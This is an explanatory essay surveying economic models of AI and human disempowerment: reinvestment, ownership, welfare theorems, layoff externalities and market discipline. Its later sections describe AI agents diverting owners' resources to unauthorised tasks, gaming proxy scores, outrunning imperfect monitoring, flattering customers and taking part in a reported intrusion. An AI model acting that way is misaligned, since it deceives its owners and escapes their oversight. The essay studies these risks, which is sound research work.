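| Share of returns spent | Yearly growth | Wealth after 50 years, as a multiple of the start | Compared with the full reinvestor |
|---|---|---|---|
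| None | 30% | about 498,000 | – |
| 1% | 29.7% | about 444,000 | 11% behind |
| 50% | 15% | about 1,080 | behind by a factor of about 460 |

Christiano's argument is about the second row. He thinks that safety and today's quality of life would take only a small part of the income of a fast-growing economy. He estimated that someone who saves 95% of their income, in a world where the average is 99%, would see their share of world wealth fall by about half while the economy grew ten-thousandfold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the saving rate, the share falls by less than a third, so his estimate was too high. He added that taxes already move much more than this from high savers to low savers.

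Basic needs also do not rise with wealth, which further helps rich owners. An owner with $1 million who takes out $30,000 at the end of each year eventually falls 10% behind the full reinvestor, but never further. An owner with $100,000 who needs the same $30,000 has to spend the whole return, so their wealth never grows. The reinvestment argument therefore works well only for people who start with a lot of capital.

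The owner in the third row is still about a thousand times richer than at the start. Kulveit and colleagues would call this relative disempowerment, in which people stay wealthy but direct a shrinking share of the economy. They distinguish it from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. The first could lead to the second if owners whose wealth grows faster bid up the price of land or energy.

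Critch agreed that supporting people costs very little in the long run, but he was thinking of the early years, when many AI-run companies and countries are competing at once and human control is expensive. If having people approve major decisions lowers a company's annual return from 30% to 25%, an owner who insists on it and reinvests everything will have, after 50 years, about a seventh as much wealth as one who reinvests everything without it. Close supervision could cost an owner much more than living comfortably would. But owners need close supervision only if they cannot trust the system, so this part of the dispute also depends on how well alignment works.

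Critch then offered a longer story in which two cultures both want to preserve human values. Inside one, a group emerges that cares only about efficiency, and its automated companies make that culture more productive. The change is too gradual to alarm anyone, and by the time the rival culture feels threatened, its easiest response is to copy the efficient group. The efficient groups in the two cultures then cooperate with each other better than the cultures do, because a simple goal such as production is easier to agree on than everything people value.

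Christiano asked why people who want power for its own sake would beat people who care about human welfare but also invest. He also doubted that the efficient groups would cooperate so well. An American manufacturer that gave its know-how to Chinese competitors would fall behind one that sold it for the best price, and selling it for the best price also serves America. Critch replied that two automated monopolies might charge each other less if both gained from it. They might, but two companies that serve their shareholders could make the same deal. Critch needs a case in which ignoring people makes a company better at bargaining, and he did not give a convincing one.

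### Who would own the machines

Tom Davidson makes a related case against gradual disempowerment (*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, 2025). He accepts that people will stop earning wages, but argues that they will still receive income because they own the companies, land and computers, and that AI systems can invest this income for them. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital. Competition gives these owners no reason to give up their ownership. The tile factory's owners can let their system make money as fast as it can, without supervising it, and still keep the legal claim to the money.

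If AI systems earned wages and could keep them, Davidson expects competition would hold those wages down. Whenever an AI worker earned more than the cost of the computing it runs on, someone could buy more computers and run another copy. Wages would fall towards the cost of computing, leaving the AI workers little to save. If wages stayed higher, governments could tax them at more than 50% and give the proceeds to people.

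One critic said that, by the same reasoning, monkeys would have nothing to fear from humans, since humans would multiply until they were all poor. Davidson answered that no part of the human economy exists to supply monkeys, whereas in his scenario people have nearly all the money to spend, so companies make computer chips only because chips help to produce things people want. The critic also argued that some companies earn more than their costs despite competition, reinvest the difference and gain a lasting lead, and that AI systems might do the same. Davidson conceded that their wages would probably not fall all the way to their costs. That makes the tax more important, but it may be hard to collect if AI systems can disguise their own consumption as business spending.

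Davidson does not think this would protect everyone. Only a small fraction of people own enough capital to live on, so he expects a strong concentration of wealth and power. He guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. As one remedy, he suggests that the state could tax AI, give everyone some of the money, and require them to invest it and spend only the yearly return.

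He also thinks it could be a serious mistake not to hand decisions to aligned AI, because people are often selfish, narrow-minded and incompetent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) supports part of this, arguing that people could keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI systems. Homeowners similarly choose where the sockets go but leave the wiring to an electrician. They can do this safely because the law punishes dangerous work and they can hire someone else next time.

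In the discussion that followed, the team behind "Gradual Disempowerment" disputed the assumption that people's investments would keep up with the economy. It is hard to buy a fund that covers the whole economy during a radical change in technology, because the most valuable companies may be new or privately held. In 2025 most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Davidson accepted that rules restricting who can invest would concentrate wealth among the people allowed to do so, but another commenter noted that the rules restrict AI systems at least as much. The team also doubted that property rights would stay secure if people had no wages to fall back on.

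They then argued that people can keep a formal claim after losing the power that came with it. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the name of the monarch, who once had a real say in how to spend it. A reader objected that English and French kings lost their powers through civil war, executions and revolution, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual loss. The objection weakens the comparison, but the general point still holds, since large shareholders today also know little about what their companies do. They can usually protect themselves by selling their shares or dismissing the directors.

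Davidson then made the strongest case he could against his own view. In his scenario, about twenty leading AI companies compete, along with hundreds of firms that adapt their systems for particular customers. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant dangers, so companies stop selling truthful AI. To keep up, owners have to use very capable systems that divert more than 99% of the value they create to their own ends and return the rest. People who see the problem hold less than 1% of the world's wealth, and everyone else takes their warnings as insults.

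He found this scenario coherent but unlikely, partly because companies need truthful AI for their own work. He also doubted that half-aligned AI would last, since companies could assign millions of AI researchers to the problem. Those researchers would either be faithful enough to solve it or so unfaithful that they sabotaged the work, a more familiar danger. Still, his scenario exposes a weakness in the second view, because markets supply what customers will pay for, and many customers will pay for reassurance.

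### Resistance, and a favourable history

Davidson expects people to respond as problems emerge. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, explains that they might respond early because people act on what they believe is coming. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, employees who expect AI to take away their bargaining power may strike, organise or vote for restrictions while they still have it. Jedlička criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes things worse, so that in their account society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition.

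Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden social break caused by the expectation of very advanced AI rather than by its arrival. The possibility of such a break makes a smooth decline less likely, but the break could still turn out badly. Companies can use their wealth to influence opinion and policy, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, and a violent conflict over automation could do great harm.

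Another criticism from 2026 is of the gradual disempowerment argument's assumption that economies and states start out serving people fairly well. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that majorities generally lost when they disagreed with economic elites. If institutions already respond mainly to wealth, most people have less protection to lose than the argument assumes, and fewer means to resist. That fits Davidson's forecast of concentrated power better than a forecast in which the wealthy lose control as well.

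One imagined history, set in 2041, describes how things could go reasonably well. Workers consult AI in the 2020s, and managers reorganise their companies around the tasks it does best. The first company without human workers appears in 2032, mostly as a gimmick. Slow adopters go bankrupt later in the 2030s, and by 2041 a clear majority of new companies are essentially AI-run. Almost every country still requires human directors, though many leave most of the job to AI. On average, the automated companies cause much less harm of the kind that leads to lawsuits than the human-run companies they replaced.

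In this story, the law does much to keep AI-run firms working for people. Regulators break up giant companies more readily than before, because an automated company loses less efficiency when it is split. After a series of scandals in 2036, the United States and the European Union make AI suppliers liable when their systems help a company break the law. The main suppliers then refuse such work. A grey market survives, in which small suppliers serve unscrupulous clients. These suppliers go bankrupt when they are caught, but by then their owners have made money.

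The story is an illustration, not a forecast, and it relies on companies using narrow AI tools inside fixed routines. Developers in 2026 already sell more independent AI agents, so companies would delegate more than they do in the story. The story's measure of success is also rather narrow, because a company can win fewer customers by fraud and still do damage that no law forbids. Many people in the story believe that automated companies are harming the fabric of society.

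### What the First Welfare Theorem would require

The second view can also draw on the First Welfare Theorem, the standard argument for competitive markets. The theorem assumes that people choose for themselves and that machines are tools. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) works out the conditions under which the theorem still holds when AI systems choose on people's behalf.

In Perrier's version, a person's welfare *W* depends on the goods they have, on their rights to make their own choices, and on the institutions around them. An AI agent acting for that person has an objective *U*, and the gap between the two is

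*D* = *U* − *W*.

For the theorem to survive, seven conditions must hold:

- Before trading begins, society has settled whether any AI systems have welfare that counts.
- Every right that affects welfare has a price, an assigned holder or legal protection.
- Each AI agent wants what its principal wants, or the market prices the difference in a way that leads the agent to choose as the principal would.
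- Nobody can manipulate other people's beliefs or preferences without paying for it or facing regulation.
- Buyers can verify the origin and quality of what they buy, who is liable for it, and whether an AI system is aligned.
- No buyer or seller can influence prices, and everyone whose welfare counts gets the best they can afford.
- People's welfare varies smoothly with what they have, and they would always like a little more of something on sale.

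The proof follows the classical one. Suppose another arrangement made somebody better off and nobody worse off. At current prices, the person who gained would need a bundle they could not afford, or they would have bought it already. Everybody else's new bundle would cost at least as much as their old one. The new arrangement would therefore cost more than the value of everything the economy can produce, which is impossible. The first step fails if an AI agent is unfaithful, because its owner might have been able to afford a better bundle that the agent didn't buy.

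Perrier also shows how much an owner can lose in this way. The loss is at most the value of *D* for the agent's choice minus its value for the best choice, and so at most twice the agent's largest error about any affordable option. Suppose one glaze is worth 100 to the tile factory's owners and another is worth 92. The agent scores them at 96 and 97 and buys the second. The owners lose 8. The first limit is 9, the sum of the two errors, and the second is 10, twice the larger error.

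This partly supports Christiano, because a nearly faithful agent can do only a little damage in any one choice. In a chain of agents, the differences between successive agents add up and may cancel out, whereas in Critch's example the errors all point the same way and multiply. But the limit on damage depends on the agent's worst error about any of its options. A more capable agent may find options nobody had considered, including some that it badly misjudges, so greater ability can weaken the guarantee.

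Three of the conditions look especially hard to meet. An AI purchasing agent that learned its owner's tastes from patchy feedback will sometimes buy the wrong things. A company that can shape what its customers want may sell them cheap goods and still leave them worse off. And if AI makes false certificates as convincing as real ones, honest and fraudulent goods sell at the same price. Perrier suggests liability, audits and corrective taxes as remedies, so in this version of the theorem markets depend heavily on public institutions. The ban on influencing prices is also a difficulty, because it would rule out the very large companies that cheap copying of AI managers might create.

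If a condition fails, the theorem no longer guarantees an efficient result, but the result may still be good. Like the original theorem, this version does not address how wealth is distributed. It compares arrangements only under existing institutions, so it cannot show whether different laws would serve people better. It also does not specify whose welfare counts, so if governments gave robots the standing they have in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, an economy that spent nearly everything on robots could count as efficient.

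## The view that AI would enlarge familiar market failures

Several of Perrier's conditions already fail in economies that people run. Companies pollute, shape their customers' tastes and charge more where they have few rivals. On the third view, AI could do harm just by pursuing profit more thoroughly than human managers do where profit and welfare already diverge, even without hidden goals or a closed machine economy. How much harm would follow depends on what restrains firms today. Automation would leave laws and competitors in place but remove the restraint that comes from managers' embarrassment, limited attention and dislike of haggling.

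### A price for every customer

The management scholar Jerry Davis (2026), in *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees*, describes an "algorithmic corporation" that offers each worker the lowest pay they will accept and charges each customer the most they will pay. Early forms of this exist. On the app ShiftKey, American nurses compete for hospital shifts by bidding down their hourly rate. In a test by the Groundwork Collective, 40 volunteers on a video call used Instacart to order the same items from the same stores at the same moment and got different prices. Instacart described these as short-term, randomised pricing tests. Davis expects AI agents to go further and infer from late bills or skipped medication how badly someone needs the work.

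The harm lies mostly in who gets the gains. Suppose a tile panel costs the factory $6 to make, and three customers would pay $7, $10 and $13 for it. If the factory charges everyone the same price, it earns the most at $10. It sells two panels and makes $8, and the customer who would have paid $13 gains $3. If it knows what each person would pay and charges that amount, it sells all three panels and makes $12, and no customer gains anything. This is more efficient, because the combined gain of buyers and seller rises from $11 to $12. A rival factory could undercut these prices, so Davis's forecast depends on weak competition or on AI agents that keep prices high together. He thinks governments could prevent much of the harm with minimum standards for all workers and limits on price discrimination.

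### What happens to whatever the target leaves out

Economists have long known that rewarding people for a measurable result can draw them away from what their employer wants, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats badly specified AI objectives as a closely related problem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove how bad the result can get. In their model, a person always wants more of each of *L* features of the world, all of which draw on the same limited resources. The person gives an AI system a target that covers only some of these features, and the system keeps raising its score until it can raise it no further.

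If the system settles on a final state, every feature omitted from its target ends at its lowest possible level. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a feature in the target, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total welfare is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best possible total is 20, with each feature at 5. Suppose the site starts with 1 for revenue, 3 for engagement and 6.7 for each of the others, a total of 17.4, and the system optimises only revenue and engagement. Welfare can rise at first, because the site was neglecting both,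 and an early trial of the system would look like a success. But if diversity and well-being cannot go below zero, the system keeps reducing them until they reach zero, which leaves revenue and engagement at 7.1 each and a total of 14.1.

A low final level is not always a disaster, since some omitted features may not matter much even at their worst. A second theorem gives the conditions under which any incomplete target eventually pushes welfare below any level one cares to name:

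- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns to each feature are enough to ensure this, given some technical assumptions.
- At least one omitted feature can fall far enough to do serious damage.

Under these conditions, the result holds for every incomplete target and every optimisation method, so choosing the measured features more carefully does not avoid it.

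A company is less free than the system in the model. The tile factory must buy its clay from someone who can refuse to sell, and it breaks the law if it dumps glaze in the river. Prices and laws like these make many omitted features affect profit. The theorem is therefore most worrying for things that nobody owns or prices and that a firm can profitably use up. Clean air is an example, because filtering the factory's smoke costs money that it could spend on kilns. The theorem also assumes a system that optimises without limit. Human managers stop well short of that, and AI-run firms would presumably go further, which is the main reason to expect old market failures to grow.

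Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to forbid the system from changing anything its target omits, which is hard when nobody can list those things. The other is to keep revising the target so that it always covers what people currently care about most relative to the resources it requires. Revision improves welfare if the system does not waste resources and does not change the world faster than people can react. Combining the two remedies produces the best possible outcome in their model. Regulation works in a similar way to revision, since each new rule changes what is profitable, so change that outpaces regulators is a danger in its own right. Critch's boards, which cancel their meetings to keep up with competitors, would be giving up the chance to revise their systems' targets.

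### The layoff trap

The spending of a firm's former employees is something its profit target almost entirely leaves out. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, build a model around this omission. It has *N* identical firms in one industry. Replacing a worker with AI saves a firm *s*, the wage minus the cost of the AI. The worker then spends less, and the industry as a whole loses sales of

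*l* = (share of income that workers spend in the industry) × (share of lost income that nothing replaces) × (wage).

The firms share the industry's sales equally, so the one that laid the worker off bears only *l*/*N* of this loss. Its rivals bear the rest. Each further task is also harder to automate than the last, at a rate *k*. If a firm automates a fraction *a* of its tasks and the industry average is *ā*, its profit per job changes by

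*sa* − *lā* − *ka*²/2.

Automating slightly more saves the firm *s* but costs it *ka* in extra difficulty and *l*/*N* in lost sales, because one firm moves the average by only 1/*N*. The firm stops automating when the savings equal the two costs, at *a* = (*s* − *l*/*N*)/*k*. If the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss of sales and stop at (*s* − *l*)/*k*.

In this example, the wage is 1 and the cost of AI is 0.3. Workers spend half their income in the industry, and new jobs or benefits replace 30% of what they lose. Then *s* = 0.7 and *l* = 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.35. With *k* = 1, the results are as follows.

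| Firms | Share of tasks automated | Extra profit per job, as a share of the wage | Fall in workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, or all deciding together | 35% | 6.1% | 24.5% |
| Two | 52.5% | 4.6% | 36.8% |
| Ten | 66.5% | 1.2% | 46.6% |
| Very many | 70% | 0% | 49% |

More competition leads to more automation and less profit. With very many firms, owners end up no richer than if nobody had automated, and workers lose about half their income. The joint optimum of 35% is best only for owners, and workers lose almost a quarter of their income even at that level.

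Every firm in the model serves its owners faithfully and foresees the outcome exactly. This is a problem for Christiano's expectation that an aligned chief executive would warn the board and seek a deal with competitors. In the model, the warning changes nothing, because a firm's best choice is the same whatever its rivals do. A firm that holds back still loses the spending of workers its rivals lay off, and it also gives up the savings from automation. In an extreme case, automation gets no harder as it proceeds and saves only 0.3 per task. Each of ten firms gains 0.3 from every task it automates and loses 0.035 as its own share of the lost demand, so all ten automate everything. Each ends up 0.05 per job worse off than before, because it also bears a share of the demand lost through its rivals' automation.

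If an AI system produces more than the worker it replaces, each firm automates faster in the hope of taking sales from its rivals. Because all the firms do this, the gains cancel out and better AI does not help them. It widens the gap between the level of automation they choose and the level that would be best for them jointly.

### Which policies change a firm's decision

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas judge each policy by whether it changes what a firm gains from automating one more task. A universal basic income does not, because it adds the same amount to spending however many workers a firm lays off. With ten firms, automating another task still saves a firm 0.7 and costs it 0.035 in sales. A tax on profits does not change how much a firm automates either. If a firm keeps 80% of its profit, the level of automation that maximises the total also maximises the firm's share. Paying out the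 tax revenue to everyone then works like a basic income.

Some measures would help in part. If retraining or wage insurance raised the replaced share of lost income from 30% to 65%, *l* would halve. The gap between how much ten firms would automate if they chose separately and if they chose jointly would also halve, from 31.5 percentage points to about 16. Giving workers a share of profits would return some money to the industry's shops, but even if ten firms gave away all their profits, they would still automate about 64% of their tasks. No firm would share profits voluntarily, because each dollar it gave away would bring back only five cents in sales. If five of the ten firms agreed to automate less, those five would automate 52.5% of their tasks, but each would gain by breaking the agreement.

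A Pigouvian tax on automation closes the gap entirely. It charges each firm for the loss it causes its rivals, which is *l*(1 − 1/*N*), or 0.315 per automated task with ten firms. Each firm then stops automating at 0.7 − 0.035 − 0.315 = 0.35, the joint optimum. The government could spend the revenue on retraining, which would reduce *l* and therefore the tax needed in later years.

In the model, basic income and profit taxes fail only as ways to slow automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that a basic income would raise living standards. Their result on basic income applies only to payments that go to everyone, since money aimed at people who have lost their jobs reduces *l*. A subsidy of 0.315 for every job a firm keeps would work in place of a tax and change the firm's decision by the same amount, though the government would have to fund it.

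An automation tax would be hard to collect. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll and procurement records, and warn that firms might move abroad to avoid it. An AI-run firm that never had employees would also have no layoffs to count. Officials would have to estimate how many people it might have hired, or tax its computing and risk penalising uses of AI that replace nobody.

### Would the lost spending come back?

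The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the industry. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that the gap narrows but remains if owners spend some of their profits there. In the example with ten firms, automation falls from 66.5% to about 64% if owners spend half their profits in the industry, and to about 52% if they spend 90%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also find that neither falling wages nor the entry of new firms closes the gap. Lower wages make automation less attractive, but if wages fall nearly to the cost of AI, workers have little to spend even when they keep their jobs.

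The model's measure of welfare counts only workers' income and owners' profits, so it leaves out the benefit of lower prices. Output is fixed in the basic version, so prices fall when people spend less, and part of what firms lose is a gain to whoever is still buying. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge, in the version where AI raises output, that their measure understates what people can consume. If lower prices were counted as a benefit, the best level of automation might be above 35%.

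The numbers are also realistic only for a very broad industry, since workers do not spend half their income on a single product such as tiles. In a narrow industry, nearly all of the lost spending would fall on other industries, so even if every tile maker in the country joined a pact, they would not take most of the damage into account.

A bigger question is what happens to the money owners save. In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, a reply to a viral Citrini Research scenario in which AI layoffs bring on a crisis by 2028, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) points out that every dollar of output is somebody's income. If workers' share of income falls from 56% to 46%, owners receive the difference, and what they save pays for investment, such as the hundreds of billions of dollars now going into data centres. This answers the worry that the money vanishes, but it does not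 rule out a slump, because output and income can fall together until they match what people are willing to spend.

The economist Alex Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, calculates how AI could reduce total output. Suppose workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents. If workers receive 60% of income, the average is 62 cents. If people also spend a fixed 38 regardless of income, total output is 38/(1 − 0.62) = 100. Now suppose AI cuts the workers' share to 5%. The average falls to 23.5 cents, and although lower prices raise the fixed part to 40, output drops to 40/(1 − 0.235), or about 52. The machines could produce far more, but nobody would buy the extra output. When Imas adds investment to the model, more than half of output would have to go into investment to keep output at its old level, compared with 15% before.

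Imas, now at Google DeepMind, built the example to find out what would make the economy shrink, and he thinks the conditions are unrealistic. In an interview with Patel, he and the economist Phil Trammell explain that owners would have to run out of things they wanted to buy and also leave their savings uninvested. Patel finds it hard to imagine investors refusing to build data centres just as AI becomes able to do almost anything. Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) adds that rapid progress would create new goods worth spending on.

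These replies are convincing against a collapse of the whole economy, but the layoff trap requires much less than that. Money that goes into data centres does not buy tiles, so tile makers might still regret automating. But their loss would be another industry's gain, and a tax meant only to protect their sales would be hard to justify. Investment could also fall sharply. Looking back on 2025, Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute called AI spending in the United States strong but fragile. He thought high share prices had so far supported demand more than data centre construction had, and share prices can fall quickly.

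New jobs could reverse the result. If people who lose their jobs move to better-paid ones, each layoff eventually raises spending, *l* becomes negative, and competing firms automate too little. The right policy would then be to subsidize automation. Albrecht expects new work to appear because people keep a comparative advantage in something. Suppose AI is a hundred times better than a person at coding but only ten times better at care. To provide the care a person could give in an hour, AI gives up coding that would take a person ten hours, while a human carer gives up only one hour of coding. The argument implies that people would have something useful to do, but it doesn't guarantee any minimum pay. Telephone operators, whose work American companies automated over about twenty years, mostly found other jobs at lower pay, according to Imas. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite similar evidence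 that people who lose their jobs suffer large and lasting losses of income. So *l* has usually been positive, at least for some years after a layoff.

The layoff model also has no central bank. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, study a whole economy in which AI raises the owners' share of income from 40% to 43% and could raise output by 10%. If the central bank keeps inflation-adjusted interest rates unchanged, weak spending by workers outweighs the gain in productivity. By their formula, output falls to 40/43 of its previous level, a drop of about 7%. If the central bank instead maintains full employment, output grows. Workers then consume less at first, but more than before once firms have added enough equipment.

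In the layoff model, a central bank that kept total spending constant would remove much of the trap by making up for the spending lost with each layoff. In effect, *l* would be zero, and 70% automation would be the best choice for the firms jointly as well as separately. The firms would no longer be harming one another, but many workers would still have lost their wages.

Fornaro and Wolf doubt that central banks could manage this alone. AI reduces the demand for labour, so full employment requires lower real wages. Employers rarely cut nominal wages, so the adjustment has to come through inflation. Later, weak spending may require interest rates below zero, which central banks can hardly achieve. Fornaro and Wolf therefore recommend employment subsidies or lower taxes on labour, which make workers cheaper to keep and support their incomes. They do not predict a slump, and in their results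 the danger depends much more on how well governments and central banks respond than on whether firms can restrain themselves.

### What employment figures show so far

Company announcements suggest that the layoffs have begun. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026 and said that AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary. They also report more than 100,000 layoffs at technology companies in 2025, with AI named as a main reason in over half the cases. Such statements are weak evidence because, as Imas warns, a company may dismiss people to show investors that it is keeping up with AI, even if the layoffs leave it worse off.

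Findings on the wider labour market are mixed. A Stanford study from August 2025, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records and found that generative AI had significantly reduced job opportunities for workers aged 22 to 25. The sociologist Antonio Casilli (2025) rejects that conclusion in *Young Workers Haven't Been Replaced by AI* and thinks economists have been looking for these workers in the wrong places. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, summarises other studies up to 2025. One linked AI to lower employment in American commuting areas. Another, covering Europe before generative AI, found that jobs grew in occupations more exposed to AI, and a third found that workers adopted chatbots quickly with little change in earnings or hours. In the interview with Patel, Imas said that any effect is hard to see in the Yale Budget Lab's analysis, apart perhaps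 from slower hiring of junior software developers.

None of these studies settles how far AI is responsible. According to Casilli, the Stanford researchers considered other explanations, such as poor university teaching during the pandemic, and judged them less reliable. Ruan cautions that measures of exposure show which jobs AI could affect, but not whether employers will adopt it or cut staff.

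Timing does not show whether AI reduced hiring, either. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022 and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so higher borrowing costs and generative AI could both have held back hiring in the years that followed. We would expect a hiring freeze if software were taking over entry-level work, but a freeze is also the cheapest way for nervous employers to save money. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare otherwise similar employers that adopted AI at different times.

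Even proof that AI slowed the hiring of young workers would not confirm the layoff trap. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say the distinctive sign would be falling profits alongside mass layoffs, especially in industries with many small competitors. They accept that job losses had not been large enough for this sign to appear. Imas told Patel that the share of Americans of prime working age who have jobs was higher in 2026 than at any time since 2000, so firms as a group had not yet been laying off the workers who buy their products.

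## Do prices and competition remove AI systems that serve their own ends?

The firms in the layoff trap all have AI that does what its owners want. But an AI system might use part of the tile factory's computing for a task nobody asked for, or build more machines like itself than the owners need. This is diversion, the use of an owner's resources for a task the owner did not authorise. Diversion costs money, so a factory that wastes a tenth of its computing should earn less than a rival that wastes none. People who trust owners and markets therefore expect market discipline to stop it. Two economic models of this expectation have different results. In one, any uncertainty about what machines do, however slight, eventually leaves people with nothing to consume. In the other, prices restrain diversion, though a danger that all firms share can weaken the restraint.

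### Machines that build copies of themselves

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes an economy in which machines use electricity to produce consumption goods and more machines. Software in each machine reserves the first *h* units of output for new machines and turns the rest into goods for people. Each new machine has the same software as the one that built it. Machines wear out after one round, so the best value of *h* is 1, where each machine builds one replacement and uses the rest of its output for people. Firms decide how much electricity each machine receives.

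Suppose a copying error produces a few machines with *h* = 1.01. They build 1% more copies than the others, and the copies do the same. If nothing checks them, their number relative to the other machines grows about 145-fold over 500 generations (1.01⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 145). Starting from one machine in a million, they would make up half the total after about 1,400 generations. That would take 14,000 years for kilns that last ten years, but less than four years for software that a company copies every day.

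Prices can stop AI systems from serving their own ends if buyers can read the software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine uses electricity costing 2 and produces 3 units of output, divided between copies of itself and consumption goods that sell for 1 each. An efficient machine makes one copy, which covers the cost of replacing the machine, and two goods, which pay for the electricity, so its owner breaks even. A self-promoting machine makes 1.5 copies and 1.5 goods. Buyers can see that its copies would waste output in the same way, so they pay nothing for them. The owner would earn 1.5 from the goods and pay 2 for electricity, so the owner does better to leave the machine switched off, and it makes no copies.

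Transparency makes it possible for prices to remove self-promoting machines but does not guarantee it. If buyers could tell copies apart but still paid the same for each, owners would have no reason to switch off the self-promoting machines, which would spread. Ely and Szentes prove only that some set of prices keeps the efficient economy stable.

When nobody can tell the machines apart, they all sell for the same price and receive the same amount of electricity, so the ones that make the most copies of themselves displace the rest. The machines multiply until each gets just enough electricity to replace itself, and at that point people consume nothing. This outcome is stable because a machine that made anything for people would make fewer copies of itself, and its line would die out.

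### Why good monitoring is not enough

The case that Ely and Szentes consider most realistic lies between these extremes. Buyers see how many copies a machine made, plus or minus an error of at most *a*. Efficient machines make one copy each, so any reading between 1 − *a* and 1 + *a* looks normal. Suppose buyers destroy all the offspring of any machine with a higher reading, the harshest penalty available. A machine that makes 1 + *d* copies then multiplies in each generation by at least

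(1 + *d*) × (the probability that the error is no more than *a* − *d*).

Buyers catch a machine that deviates by *d* only if the error falls within *d* of its maximum. If very large errors are rare, the chance of detection falls much faster than *d*, so for small enough deviations the copying advantage exceeds the market's penalty. Suppose errors can reach *a* = 0.1 and become steadily rarer towards that limit, so that the chance of detection is *d*²/(2*a*²). Buyers catch a machine with a 5% advantage (*d* = 0.05) 12.5% of the time, which is enough to eliminate its line. They catch a machine with a 1% advantage only 0.5% of the time, so its line still grows by about 0.5% per generation.

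Ely and Szentes conclude that any imperfection in monitoring, however small, leaves zero human consumption as the only stable outcome. The theorem doesn't cover how long the economy takes to get there, and better monitoring can delay that outcome considerably. In the example, the most successful deviation doubles its share in about 140 generations. If errors can only reach 0.01, its advantage is 0.01% and it needs nearly 14,000 generations to double. The theorem also requires errors that tail off gradually. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would catch a machine with a 1% advantage 5% of the time, and destroying its offspring would keep it from spreading.

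The model also makes assumptions that matter more in practice. Nobody can rewrite the software or install a clean copy, and people keep supplying all their electricity even when it earns them nothing. Real owners would notice a long fall in consumption and could cut the power, even if they couldn't tell which machines caused it. So the result is more convincing as an account of slow drift that prices do not correct than as a forecast of starvation.

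### An agent that weighs profit against a score

The machines in Ely and Szentes take no notice of prices. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, gives AI agents an objective that includes profit, so prices can influence what they do. Each firm has AI capacity *A*. Its agent uses an amount *b* for an unauthorised task and the rest for useful work. The unauthorised task earns a proxy score, such as a pass on a quality inspection without any improvement in the tiles. The owner knows what the agent values but cannot enforce how it uses the capacity. The agent chooses *b* to maximise

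*J* = *m*(*X*) × Π(*A* − *b*) + *f*(*b*).

Here Π is the firm's profit, which depends on useful capacity, and *f*(*b*) is the proxy score. *X* is the total diversion at all firms, and *m*(*X*) is the share of profit that the agent expects to survive any economy-wide loss. Each further unit of diversion adds less to the score than the last, according to *f*(*b*) = ψ log(1 + *b*/*b*₀), where ψ is the weight on the score and *b*₀ sets how quickly the returns diminish. An agent that diverts anything does so up to the point where

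*m* × (profit from one more unit of useful capacity) = ψ/(*b*₀ + *b*).

The left side is what the agent gives up by diverting one more unit, and the right side is what it gains. If ψ is small enough, the agent loses more than it gains by diverting even the first unit, so it diverts nothing. An imperfect objective therefore need not cause any loss.

If the agents at every factory start diverting more capacity from useful work, workers have less AI support and produce less, so employers want fewer of them at the going wage. The number of people looking for work is fixed in the model, so the wage falls until employers hire everyone. Cheaper labour and the scarcity of useful AI work both make that work more profitable, so agents return some capacity to it. Pinter calls this price discipline.

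Price discipline limits diversion but does not necessarily end it. Output, profits and wages are all lower than they would be if agents diverted nothing, and workers bear part of the loss because falling wages are what restrain the agents. Diversion does not necessarily rise when AI-run firms need fewer people. In a variant of the model, Pinter reduces the share of tasks that need people from 65% to 55%, with AI capacity unchanged. Wages then restrain agents less, but useful AI work also earns more, so diversion falls from 11.4% to 6.6% of capacity. Wages fall by 11%, while output rises by 5%. None of these examples removes labour altogether.

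### When every firm faces the same danger

Diversion at one firm can harm others. In a 2026 test of AI capabilities at OpenAI, about 700 agents took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, report. Pinter includes this danger by letting total diversion raise the probability of a common loss:

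*q* = 1 − *e*^(−ξ*X*),

where ξ measures how dangerous diversion is. The loss destroys part of everyone's income but leaves the proxy scores untouched, since an agent that has already passed an inspection keeps its pass. As the danger grows, *m* falls and profit counts for less in the agent's objective. The agent diverts more, which increases the danger again. If a loss reduced the scores by the same proportion as profit, this feedback would vanish.

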